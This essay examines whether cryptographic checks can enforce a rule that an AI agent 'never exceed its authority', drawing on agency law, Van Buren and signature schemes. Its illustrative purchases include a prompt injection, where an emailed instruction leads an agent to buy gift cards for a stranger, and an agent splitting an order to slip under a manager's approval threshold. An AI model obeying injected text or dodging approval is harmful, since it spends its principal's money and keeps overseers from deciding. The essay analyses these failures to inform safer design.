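# Whether cryptographic guarantees can express governance rules such as "never exceed authority"

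## A rule about authority and a guarantee about data

Cryptography protects data against an adversary. Its methods keep a message private, show who sent it, or reveal that someone altered it, and each modern method comes with a mathematical statement of what it protects and against whom. Developers now apply these methods to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act on behalf of a person or organisation (the principal). *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) gives as examples a travel assistant that books a flight, an enterprise agent that approves an invoice and a software agent that deploys code.

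Principals have mostly used ordinary language to limit the people who act for them, with rules such as "never exceed your authority." An agent's authority is what the principal has empowered the agent to do, including what the principal implied without writing it down. Applying the rule therefore requires judging what the instruction was for and how a reasonable person would have read it. A cryptographic guarantee, by contrast, concerns strings of bits, keys and computations. If such guarantees can express rules about authority, a company could give an agent a budget and have mathematical assurance that the agent will stay within its remit. If they can express those rules only in part, the company needs to know which part it must cover by other means.

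In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu point out that older governance arrangements assumed a human delegate, who could interpret an ambiguous instruction, ask about it, or decline to act. They write that automated systems act as far as their rules permit. That describes the software that checks an agent's orders better than it describes the agent. An agent built on a language model interprets its instructions, sometimes badly, while the checking software applies fixed conditions. Those conditions determine the agent's permission, meaning what a technical system will let it do. An agent may be permitted to do something it has no authority to do, or be blocked from doing something it has the authority to do.

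### The Leeds purchasing agent

Suppose a company tells its AI agent to buy supplies for the Leeds office from suppliers A, B and C, up to £5,000 a month. Any order of £1,500 or more needs the manager's approval. The agent must never exceed its authority.

A programmer turns as much of this as possible into a predicate, which is a condition on data that is either true or false and that a machine can evaluate. Write *s* for the supplier, *a* for the amount of the order in pounds and *t* for what the agent has already spent that month. The check accepts an order when

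*s* is A, B or C, **and** *t* + *a* ≤ 5,000, **and** (*a* < 1,500 **or** the order carries the manager's approval).

The check might run on the company's purchasing server or in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers) and moves assets when its coded conditions are met. In both cases, the check lets through any order that satisfies the predicate and blocks all others.

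Now take four purchases, each judged as if the agent had spent nothing else that month.

| Purchase | What the check tests | Check | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paper from A | listed supplier; £900; month's total £900 | accepts | proper |
| 2. Gift cards from A, sent to an address planted in an email | listed supplier; £900; month's total £900 | accepts | improper |
| 3. Four desk orders on one day from a listed supplier | listed supplier; £1,200 each; month's total £4,800 | accepts all four | defeats the approval rule |
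| 4. Mops from D, after a pipe bursts while A, B and C are closed | unlisted supplier; £40; month's total £40 | refuses | arguably proper |

The gift cards are a case of prompt injection, which is text that an AI agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. Someone emailed the agent an order for the cards, with an address of the sender's choosing, and the agent obeyed. Supplier A sells gift cards, so the purchase meets every coded condition. The check can't distinguish the paper (purchase 1) from the gift cards (purchase 2), because the supplier, amount and total are identical and it tests nothing else that differs between them.

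A single £4,800 order for the desks would have gone to the manager. Each of the four smaller orders is £300 below the approval threshold, and together they are £200 below the monthly cap, so the manager never hears of a purchase that the approval rule was meant to send to her. The agent may have split the order to avoid her, or simply bought the desks one at a time. That matters for blame, but either way she doesn't get to decide whether the purchase goes ahead.

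The mop purchase is the hard case. A sensible employee with water coming through the ceiling might well buy £40 of mops from whoever is open and explain afterwards, and most managers would be glad. But the company named three suppliers, and perhaps it had reasons for leaving D out.

So the check wrongly allows purchases 2 and 3 and wrongly rejects purchase 4. The programmer could catch purchases 2 and 3 by adding a condition on delivery addresses and another that sums the day's orders. Neither condition would help with purchase 4, where the check is already too strict.

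### Keys, hash functions and commitments

Cryptography enters because the check depends on data that somebody could forge or alter, such as the manager's approval or the list of suppliers.

A key is a string of bits, usually random, that controls a cryptographic operation. In the older arrangement, two parties share one secret key. In public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced in 1976, each party has a secret key that it keeps and a public key that it publishes. The manager signs an approval with her secret key, and the purchasing system verifies the signature with her public key. This works only if no one else can use her secret key. If she leaves her laptop unlocked, anyone who sits down at it can produce signatures that verify as hers.

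A hash function turns a message of any length into a short digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists three properties that an approved function should have:

- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest.
- Preimage resistance: given a randomly chosen digest, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
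- Second-preimage resistance: given one input, nobody can feasibly find another with the same digest.

Cryptographic hash functions let a short digest stand in for a long document. If the company records the digest of its purchasing policy and someone later changes £5,000 to £50,000, the altered file will produce a different digest. A matching digest shows that the file is unchanged, but not whether £5,000 was the right figure to begin with.

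Collisions are easier to find than preimages because any two hashed inputs can collide. After hashing *q* inputs, a searcher has about *q*²/2 pairs to compare. Each pair matches with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so a match becomes likely once *q* approaches 2¹²⁸. NIST therefore rates SHA-256 at 128 bits of strength against collisions, half its output length, and at 256 bits against preimages.

Commitments build on hashing. Like a sealed envelope, a commitment lets one party fix a value now and reveal it later. To commit to a message *m*, the sender picks a long random string *w* and publishes the digest H(*m*, *w*). To open the commitment, she reveals *m* and *w*, and anyone can recompute the digest and check that it matches. A good commitment is *binding*, meaning the sender cannot feasibly open it to two different messages, and *hiding*, meaning the receiver learns nothing useful about the message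 from the digest before the commitment is opened.

Binding follows directly from collision resistance, since two different openings of one digest would be a collision. Hiding needs the random string *w*. If the manager commits to either "approve" or "refuse" by hashing the bare word, the receiver can hash both words and see which one matches. Including *w* in the hash means he would have to guess *w* as well. Even then, collision resistance alone does not make this construction hiding, because a function could resist collisions and still leak part of its input. Halevi and Micali solved this problem with a different construction in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing*. They proved it secure assuming only collision-free hashing, even against a receiver with unlimited computing power.

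In the Leeds case, the company could send its auditor a commitment to May's spending limits on 1 May and open it on 1 June. The auditor would then know that the company had fixed those limits by 1 May and had not swapped them afterwards. He would still have to judge whether the limits were sensible.

### The form of every guarantee

The explanation so far has relied on words like "feasibly" and "useful". Cryptographers replace them with a definition that has the same form for almost every scheme. In *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, Boneh and Shoup (2017) describe it as a game between an adversary, which is any algorithm trying to break the scheme, and a challenger, which runs the scheme according to fixed rules.

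Take the hiding property. In Experiment 0 the challenger commits to "approve", and in Experiment 1 it commits to "refuse". The adversary receives the commitment and outputs 0 or 1. Let W₀ be the event that it outputs 1 in Experiment 0, and W₁ the event that it outputs 1 in Experiment 1. Its *advantage* is

|Pr[W₀] − Pr[W₁]|.

An adversary that behaves identically in both experiments has advantage 0, and one that always tells them apart has advantage 1. In an equivalent version, the challenger tosses a coin to choose the experiment and the adversary guesses the result. An adversary that guesses right 51 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.02, twice its edge over a fair coin. For binding, the advantage is the probability that the adversary produces valid openings of one commitment to two different messages.

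The scheme is secure if every *efficient* adversary has a *negligible* advantage. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter, a number that the designer can raise for more protection, though this makes keys longer and operation slower. A function *f* is negligible if, for every positive constant *c*, |*f*(*n*)| is smaller than 1/*n*ᶜ once *n* is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/*n*¹⁰⁰ is not, even though it looks tiny. Boneh and Shoup warn that these definitions model the intuitive ideas "only very crudely", so even for a technical notion, the formal version does not quite match what people had in mind.

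A patient and wealthy attacker might run at most roughly 10,000 computers for ten years. If each machine hashed a billion inputs a second, together they would hash about 3 × 10²¹ inputs, and the probability of finding a SHA-256 collision by brute force would be around 4 in 10³⁵. With a million times as many machines, the probability would still be only about 4 in 10²³.

A cryptographic guarantee has the form *if a stated assumption holds, then for every efficient adversary the probability of a stated event is negligible.* For the manager's approvals, the assumption is that some mathematical problem underlying the signature scheme is hard to solve. The adversary is anyone who can read and send messages on the company's network but lacks her secret key. The event is that the purchasing system accepts an approval as hers when she never signed it.

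Cryptographic assumptions sometimes fail. SHA-1, an older hash function, was once standard in digital signatures. NIST deprecated it in 2011 and disallowed it for signatures at the end of 2013, citing a published attack and the growing potential of brute force. NIST now puts its strength against collisions below 80 bits. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Boneh and Shoup (2016) add that one specification or programming error can make the most secure system completely insecure. Engineers can manage these risks by retiring old functions and reviewing code.

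A guarantee of this form establishes a formal property, a mathematically defined statement about a scheme, so the event must be one that a referee could recognise from the data in the game. A referee could recognise that the system accepted an approval that the manager's key never signed, but not that "the agent exceeded its authority" until someone replaces that phrase with a predicate on the data. The guarantee then covers the predicate, but not any difference between the predicate and the rule, which Gabbay calls the "specification gap".

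### From "the check passed" to "the agent had authority"

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a review of about 80 standards, papers and industry documents, call it a "category error" to assume that cryptographic correctness implies semantic correctness. An agent under the control of an injected prompt, they observe, keeps a correctly signed token and a matching model hash, and every cryptographic check still passes. Theirs is an argument from how the mechanisms work rather than a count of incidents, but purchase 2 bears it out. "Category error" does make the gap sound like a single leap, however, when there are several places at which the inference can break. To get from "the check passed" to "the agent had authority", all of the following must be true:

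1. The right key signed the order.
2. The holder of that key meant the act.
3. The act fits the encoded grant.
4. The encoding matches the rule.
5. The grantor had the power to grant what the rule grants.

Each later section tests one or more of these steps.

Purchase 1 satisfies every step, on the ordinary assumption that the company was entitled to spend its own money. Purchase 2 fails at step 2, because the company never meant to send gift cards to a stranger, even though its agent's key signed the order. It also fails at step 4, because the encoding has no condition on what the agent buys or where the goods go. The desk purchase fails only at step 4, because the code counts orders and the approval rule was about purchases. The mop order fails at step 3, but if the agent should have bought the mops, the fault is at step 4, where the programmer wrote a list narrower than the authority it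 represented. So neither a refusal nor an acceptance is conclusive evidence of whether a purchase was within the agent's authority.

Bucci and Lu explain why step 4 is so difficult. A credential, meaning signed data that states who someone is or what they may do, necessarily simplifies the legal and organisational arrangement behind it. It can record that a system may perform a class of actions but omit the purposes and conditions attached to that permission. They add that a valid delegation does not by itself show that an action is appropriate under current conditions. The burst pipe and the planted email are both examples of this problem.

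None of the four purchases tests step 5, but a small change to the story would. Suppose the manager who set the £5,000 cap could commit only £3,000 a month. The programmer encodes her instruction perfectly, the agent buys £4,000 of ordinary office supplies over the month, and every signature verifies. The agent has still spent £1,000 more than she had the power to authorise. As Bucci and Lu put it, an automated system generates no authority of its own and can only exercise what a principal holds and passes on.

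## What exceeding authority means in law

The rule that the Leeds company gave its AI agent comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) is a standard statement of the principles that US courts apply. An English court would probably decide a dispute in Leeds, but English law uses the same main ideas, with some differences of detail.

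An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, since section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship between persons. The legal tests still define what the rule means, because a company that tells its software never to exceed its authority presumably wants it to stay within the limits that would apply to a human buyer with the same instructions. The four purchases are therefore analyzed first as if a human buyer had made them.

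### Actual authority

Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done, and that belief accords with what the principal has communicated. An order form does not record what the agent believed, whether the belief was reasonable, or what the principal had said or done to produce it.

Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, extends authority beyond the principal's words to acts that those words imply and acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Someone told to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol on the principal's behalf. Under the same section, an agent whom Paul hires to buy rare books may sign a contract to buy them, but not one that sends Paul's unrelated injury claims to arbitration. In *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018),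 the court held that a lawyer whose job was tax and estate planning went beyond their authority by signing hospital admission papers that contained an arbitration agreement.

In another Open Casebook example, a photographer's business manager, Anne, may endorse and deposit cheques but understands from her employer that she may not commit him to anything else. One cheque has a line printed on the back stating that endorsement releases all claims against the payer. Anne has actual authority to deposit the cheque but, under the test in section 2.01, not to release the claims, although a single signature purports to do both.

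Under section 2.02(2), an unclear instruction has the meaning that the agent knows the principal intended. If the agent does not know what the principal intended, the instruction has the meaning that a reasonable person in the agent's position would give it in context.

The paper order is within the buyer's authority. The gift card purchase is outside it because the request came from a stranger. Even if the email had been a perfect forgery of one from the manager, and the buyer had reasonably believed it, the company itself would have communicated nothing to suggest that it wanted gift cards.

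The desk case depends largely on what the buyer understood. If he knew that the company wanted the manager to see large purchases, and split this one to keep it from her, he knowingly acted against the company's meaning. If he never thought about it, a court would consider how a reasonable buyer would have understood four desk orders to one supplier in one day. Such a buyer would probably have noticed that he was making a single £4,800 purchase. The answer might well change if four departments had each asked for a desk at a different hour, even though the orders would look exactly the same.

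The buyer may or may not have had authority to buy the mops from D. The company wanted the office supplied and running, and it presumably wrote its list with ordinary weeks in mind. But it named three suppliers, section 8.09 obliges an agent to follow lawful instructions, and an incidental act normally helps to carry out an instruction rather than set it aside. If the buyer knew that the company had dropped D after a dispute, he had no authority to go there. If nobody had ever thought about D, buying £40 of mops there during a flood looks incidental. The answer also depends on whether he could have phoned the manager.

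### Apparent authority

An agent without actual authority can still bind the principal. Under section 2.03, an agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes the agent is authorised and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Actual authority depends instead on the agent's own reasonable belief, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains.

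Suppose the company opened accounts with A, B and C, introduced the buyer to them as its purchaser, and has paid every invoice since. The desk supplier doesn't know about the £1,500 threshold and can reasonably treat each order as authorised, so the company must pay. A has a weaker claim for the gift cards, because the unfamiliar delivery address might have prompted a careful seller to ring and check, but the company may still have to pay for them even though it never wanted them. D has the weakest claim, because it has only the buyer's word that he was authorised, and an agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming it. The company may therefore be free to refuse D's bill, even though it was glad to get the mops, unless it gave the buyer something that outsiders would take as proof of his position, such as a purchasing card.

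A limit that the company keeps to itself gives it little protection against suppliers. Under section 2.06(2), this is true even when the supplier doesn't know that the buyer is acting for someone else. The hidden principal can't rely on instructions that reduce the agent's authority below what an outsider would reasonably have expected had they known about the principal. A £5,000 cap in the company's purchasing code is such a limit. If the check failed and let through a £6,000 order for paper from A, the company would probably owe A the full amount.

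### Ratification

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards. Deborah DeMott, the scholar responsible for drafting the Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that this approval binds the principal as if the agent had acted with actual authority. If the pipe burst on a Saturday and the manager tells D on Monday that the company will honour the order, the law treats the Saturday order as authorised.

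The approval must be informed and specific. DeMott describes *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case in which an attorney settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and absconded with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping the payment, but the court held that, without further findings of fact, his conduct did not clearly amount to ratification. Nothing he signed indicated that taking the fund's money would count as approving the settlement. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, similarly requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events.

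If the Leeds manager signs off a monthly total of £4,800 without learning that it covers four desks bought at once, she has not ratified the purchase. If she learns all the facts and keeps the desks, a court may infer that she has ratified it. She can't keep the desks and reject the price. Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* notes, in its commentary on California's jury instruction, that a principal may not split the transaction.

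Ratification gives the principal a valuable choice, which DeMott compares to a financial option. The principal can wait to see how prices move before deciding whether to adopt the deal, while the seller, who thinks the deal is done, turns other customers away. In fairness to the seller, the law therefore limits the principal's freedom to ratify.

### Power and duty

When a company's buyer exceeds his authority, his purchase may fail to bind the company, or it may bind the company even though he should not have made it. The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, in *Hohfeld on Rights*, distinguished legal ability from permission in a scheme of eight legal relations. A *power* is the ability to change someone's legal position, as a buyer does when he commits his employer to pay, and its opposite is a *disability*. A *duty* is a requirement to do something or refrain from it, and its opposite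 is a *privilege*, the freedom to act as one likes in that respect. A buyer can therefore have the power to make a purchase that binds the company and also a duty not to make it.

An act without power has no legal effect. Suppose a statute lets a library board borrow up to £1 million and makes any larger loan void. If the board's treasurer signs for £2 million, the loan contract creates no debt, even if the paperwork is in order, although the lender may have some other way to recover the money. Lawyers call such an act *ultra vires*, "beyond the powers". Under section 3.04(2) of the Restatement, the law governing an organisation determines whether it has the capacity to act as a principal and how outsiders are affected if it doesn't. Many countries protect people who deal with a company that has gone beyond its own constitution, so the risk to outsiders is more serious with public bodies.

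Later approval may not make the loan valid either. According to DeMott, English law allows a principal to ratify an act only if it had the capacity to do the act both when the agent acted and when it ratified. In the United States, a principal that existed when the agent acted needs capacity only when it ratifies.

An act in breach of duty, by contrast, can take full effect. Under Section 8.09, an agent has a duty to act only within actual authority. A buyer who splits the desk order breaches that duty but still binds the company, which must pay the supplier and seek to recover any loss from the buyer. DeMott notes that an agent who unknowingly exceeds their authority is still in breach, so good faith does not excuse the buyer.

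| Purchase | Did the buyer bind the company? | Did the buyer breach a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paper | Yes | No |
| 2. Gift cards | Yes, if A reasonably trusted the order | Yes, even if the email fooled him |
| 3. Desks | Almost certainly | Yes, if a reasonable buyer would have seen one purchase |
| 4. Mops | Only if the instructions implied authority, D had grounds to trust him, or the company ratifies | Only if the instructions did not imply authority |

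A technical check takes away an ability. When the purchasing server refuses an order, nothing reaches the supplier, and the result resembles a legal disability. But "never exceed your authority" mainly states a duty, so the programmer has to turn a duty into an inability. If she can describe the forbidden acts exactly, the company no longer has to trust the agent to refrain from them. Otherwise, the agent can still break the rule. Passing a check also doesn't create a legal power. The library board's treasurer could hold a valid signing key for a £2 million loan, but the key would not create the legal power to borrow the money.

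### *Van Buren v. United States*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant in Georgia whose login let him do more than his employer had authorised. In an FBI sting, an acquaintance offered Nathan Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in the state's law-enforcement database, supposedly to find out whether a woman was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search with his own valid credentials, although he knew from his training that department policy forbade personal use of the database.

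Prosecutors charged Nathan Van Buren under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. The Act uses authorisation in a computer-security sense, and defines the phrase as using permitted access to obtain information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain". A jury convicted him, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three.

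Justice Amy Coney Barrett, for the majority, read the word "so" as referring to the method stated earlier in the definition, which is using a computer that one may access. A worker who may open Folder Y but not Folder X therefore violates the clause by going into Folder X, but not by taking a file from Folder Y for a bad reason. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". She noted that a 1984 version of the law had referred to the purposes of access and that Congress later removed the reference. She also warned that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who send personal emails from work computers. Guilt would even depend on how an employer worded its rule. If one police department forbade officers to use a database for private ends, and another forbade them to use information from it for private ends, only officers in the first department would be committing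 a crime.

Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, argued that an entitlement always depends on circumstances. A valet may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride, and an employee may pull the fire alarm in a fire but not to delay a meeting. Thomas accepted the image of gates but thought that whether a gate is open could depend on circumstances. An employee who may normally log in while travelling has no authorisation to do so in a country where his employer has told him not to. Thomas also found it odd that, under the majority's reading, a worker who deletes every file he can reach before resigning does not violate the statute, while one who opens a forbidden games folder to play solitaire does.

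In footnote 8, the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether only technical limits can close a gate, or whether limits in contracts and policies can too. If a police manual forbids officers to open juvenile records but the software lets them in, the case does not establish whether an officer who opens one has passed a closed gate. Lawfare pointed to the opinion's next footnote, which suggests that the gate might be authentication, such as a password check. The digital-rights group EFF took Barrett's remarks on drafting as a sign that websites will not easily avoid the ruling through clever wording in their terms.

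The case settles that, under this clause of this statute, a bad purpose alone does not turn permitted access into a crime, but it does not make purpose irrelevant to authority. Barrett wrote that Van Buren had plainly flouted his department's policy, and conceded that the government "might have a point" if the Act had not defined "exceeds authorized access." Under sections 8.02 and 8.05 of the Restatement, an agent must not profit from a third party through his position or use the principal's confidential information for his own purposes. By those standards Van Buren's conduct was a clear breach, even though his login gave him access. Barrett's worry about mass criminality matters little to a principal who only wants its agent to keep to its remit, since a company can forbid personal email without wanting anyone prosecuted for it. Her reading describes what a login check can establish, but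 Thomas's is closer to what "never exceed your authority" means. The same dispute comes up when someone drains a smart contract using only moves that its code allows.

### When the buyer is software

If the buyer is an AI agent, a court must first decide whose act the order was. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, addresses this in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 and later published with a guide. A model law is a template that has no legal force until a state enacts it.

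Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does. Without such an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome is not in itself a reason to deny attribution. The guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. To identify the user, a court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited. Attribution identifies the person behind the act, and other law, including the law of agency, determines the consequences.

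The drafters also considered a rule on state of mind but left the matter to judges. Such a rule would have mattered here because actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes. According to the guide, one suggestion was to look at how someone had designed the system and the circumstances in which they deployed it.

Article 8, which is optional, deals with unexpected actions by a system. The guide starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of its own system's output. Article 8 relieves the business only if it could not reasonably have expected the action *and* the other party knew, or should have known, that the business did not expect it. The guide includes cases in which a third party has interfered with the system, so the article could cover the gift cards. But prompt injection is a well-known weakness of AI agents, and a court could find that a company whose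 purchasing agent reads outside email should have expected something of the kind. Even if the court found otherwise, the outcome would also depend on whether the strange delivery address should have alerted A.

The mop order may bind the company more readily if software placed it than if a human buyer did. With a human buyer, D would have needed some sign from the company that the buyer had authority. UNCITRAL attributes the software's order to the company as the system's user, so D might not need such a sign.

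Guidance since 2024 is still tentative. The European Law Institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting clauses that businesses could use, but the Institute had not approved their working draft of May 2026. Lawyers also disagree about how much a user must have intended. *Agentic commerce*, a commentary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes L. H. Scholz's argument that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intention to support a contractual promise. On that view, an AI agent told only to "keep the office running" might not bind the company. The Model Law supports the opposite view, since its guide does not require the user to know about the system's individual operations.

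### What a formal version would have to capture

A predicate that matched the legal rule would need far more information than the supplier, the amount and the running total. To capture implied scope, it would have to accept useful acts that nobody had listed, such as paying a delivery charge or replacing a discontinued brand of paper. No list of such acts is ever complete, a difficulty that legal philosophers call open texture. The predicate would also have to reject unwanted effects attached to a permitted act, like the release on the back of Anne's cheque.

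A request need not include its purpose. An officer investigating a crime could have sent the database the same query that Van Buren sent. The system could require a case number, but an officer willing to sell a search may also be willing to enter a false number.

Authority can end without anyone revoking it. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, actual authority ends when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer consent. If the Leeds office closes on 10 May, the authority to buy its supplies probably ends too. Even an express revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it, and apparent authority continues until the supplier can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. A single expiry date on a credential can't represent all of this. Bucci and Lu recommend evaluating authority when the agent acts, and admit that a revocation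 may still arrive while an action is under way. Their approach helps only with changes that someone has recorded, so the purchasing server could still approve an order after the office closes if nobody has entered the closure.

Exceptions are difficult because they often depend on how the agent obtained them. Under section 8.06, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as the buyer ordering from his own firm. The consent counts only if the agent acted in good faith, dealt fairly and disclosed the material facts, and a record of the manager's approval does not show what the buyer told her.

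Because approval can come later, whether a purchase was authorised can change after the check has run. A check that refused the mops on Saturday may have applied the company's rule correctly, but if the buyer had got them some other way, the manager could have approved the purchase retroactively on Monday. A formal version of the rule would have to allow this and establish that she knew what she was approving.

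## What a valid digital signature shows

When a manager approves a large order, the purchasing server receives a digital signature and can check only whether it is valid. That check doesn't cover what she knew or whether she had the power to approve the order, both of which a court would consider when deciding whether she had authorised the purchase.

### How signing works

A signature scheme consists of three algorithms. Key generation produces a secret key *sk* and a matching public key *pk*. Signing takes *sk* and a message *m* and produces a signature σ. Verification takes *pk*, *m* and σ and either accepts or rejects. A properly made signature always verifies:

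Verify(*pk*, *m*, Sign(*sk*, *m*)) = accept.

Schnorr signatures are one of the simplest examples. They use powers of a number *g*, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime *p*. The powers repeat after *q* steps, where *q* is also prime.

- **Key generation.** The manager's device picks a random number *x* as her secret key and publishes X = *g*ˣ.
- **Signing.** The device picks a fresh random number *r* and computes R = *g*ʳ. It hashes R, X and the order together to get a number *c*, then computes *s* = *r* + *cx*, keeping the remainder after division by *q*. The signature is the pair (R, *s*).
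- **Verification.** The server recomputes *c* and accepts if *g*ˢ = R · Xᶜ.

The equation holds for a genuine signature because *g*ʳ⁺ᶜˣ = *g*ʳ · (*g*ˣ)ᶜ. For example, if *p* = 23, *g* = 2, *q* = 11 and the secret key is 7, the public key is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. If *r* = 3 and the hash gives *c* = 4, then R = 8 and *s* = 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, which reduces to 9 when divided by 11. The server accepts the signature because 2⁹ and 8 × 13⁴ both leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 23. Anyone could find a secret key this small by trying all the possibilities, but real schemes use numbers far too large for that. If someone changes £1,800 to £8,100 in the signed order, *c* changes and the old *s* no longer satisfies the equation.

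### The forgery game

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest published the standard definition of a secure signature scheme in 1988. The definition uses a game between a challenger and an adversary, like the one described earlier for commitments.

1. The challenger generates *sk* and *pk*, and gives *pk* to the adversary.
2. The adversary names a message *m*₁ and the challenger signs it. The adversary may repeat this with *m*₂, *m*₃ and so on, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures.
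3. The adversary outputs a message *m*\* and a signature σ\*. It wins if Verify(*pk*, *m*\*, σ\*) = accept and it never asked the challenger to sign *m*\*.

The adversary's advantage is its probability of winning. If this advantage is negligible for every efficient adversary, the scheme is *existentially unforgeable under chosen-message attack*. "Existentially" means that a forgery on any new message counts, even a meaningless one, and "chosen-message" means that the adversary can choose which messages the challenger signs.

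Suppose the server accepts an approval of order *m* that nobody signed with the manager's secret key. Whoever made it had only her public key and her signatures on other messages. The adversary in the game has the same information, so the same method would win the game with the same probability, which is negligible. Therefore, if the scheme is secure and the public key really is hers, someone with access to her secret key almost certainly signed exactly the bits of *m*. Someone has access if they hold a copy of the key or can make the device that stores it sign.

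A valid signature does not show when it was made or how many purchases it was meant to cover. An approval signed in May for £1,800 of chairs will verify again in June, so to reject repeats the server needs a unique number on each order and a record of the numbers already used.

The game also lets the adversary request a signature on any message it chooses. Cryptographers allow this because a scheme that survives such an attack will also survive weaker ones. But it means that a fraudster who tricks the manager into signing a false invoice hasn't forged a signature, because the game permits him to request one.

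### From the key to the person

A valid signature shows that the right key signed the order, which is only one of the five conditions for inferring authority from a passed check. It does not identify the person who used the key. The manager's assistant may know her PIN, or malicious software may send requests to her signing device. The company may also have several AI agents share an API key, a secret string that software presents to gain access, and the key then can't show which agent acted. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared API keys.

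The October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance may be an extreme example. Attackers took roughly $6.3 billion from its hot wallets, which stay online so that customers can withdraw funds. Binance's preliminary statement reported no evidence that its private keys had leaked (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026, *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*). The analytics firm TRM Labs concluded that the exchange's own signing system had signed for the attackers, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack*. If TRM is right, the keys worked as designed and the signatures were genuine, but no customer had asked for the withdrawals. *Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody* (2026) likewise notes that a Bitcoin node can verify that the required keys signed, but the exchange has to decide whether the customer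 authorised the payment.

Even if the manager used her own key, the signature doesn't show what she saw, because the software that displays an order is separate from the calculation that signs it. She may have misread the order, signed it without reading it, or signed because someone threatened her. She may also have had no right to approve it. If the company dismissed her that morning and nobody removed her public key from the server, her signature will still verify that afternoon.

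### Several keys and the two-person rule

Organisations have long guarded against one person's failings by requiring two people to act together. A bank, for example, may split the combination to a vault between two employees. The cryptographic version is a *k*-of-*n* rule, under which at least *k* of *n* keyholders must approve an act.

In the simplest multi-signature scheme, each keyholder has an ordinary key pair, and the verifier checks for valid signatures from *k* different keys on its list. A threshold scheme has one public key, and each keyholder has a share of the matching secret key. Any *k* keyholders can together produce one signature, which usually looks the same regardless of which *k* took part.

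A 2-of-3 threshold scheme can split a key using a straight line. Take the secret key 7 from the earlier example and draw the line *f*(*z*) = 7 + 3*z*, again keeping remainders after division by 11. The three keyholders receive *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 2 and *f*(3) = 5. Two points determine a line, so any two keyholders can find *f*(0), the secret. The first two would compute 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which reduces to 7. A single point is consistent with every possible secret, so one keyholder alone learns nothing about it. For larger values of *k*, the scheme uses a curve that *k* points determine.

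The keyholders never need to reassemble the key. In a Schnorr signature, *s* is the sum *r* + *cx*, so each keyholder can compute a part from their own share, and the parts add up to *s*. FROST, a threshold version of Schnorr that Syed and colleagues discuss, does this in two rounds of messages.

If a *k*-of-*n* check passes, then, under assumptions like those for a single signature, at least *k* keys or shares signed the same bits. This doesn't show that *k* people independently agreed, because one person may hold or steal several keys. In June 2022, thieves took about $100 million from Harmony Bridge, a service for moving assets between blockchains, after compromising the private keys of two of its five signers, according to *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026). Keyholders may also rely on each other. The third to sign may see two approvals and assume that somebody has checked.

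The signers may also all depend on the same source of information. Suppose each of three signers would wrongly approve a bad transaction one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve it one time in a thousand. If the mistakes come from a shared screen that misleads everyone one time in ten, all three will approve it that often, and adding a fourth signer who uses the same screen won't help. Syed and colleagues point out that in threshold signing, a quorum can endorse a malicious request if every participant trusts one compromised approval service.

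### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit was moving funds from a cold wallet, which it normally kept offline, to a hot wallet. The cold wallet was a smart contract that required three signatures. Bybit's signers, who managed it through a web interface called Safe{Wallet}, gave three valid approvals.

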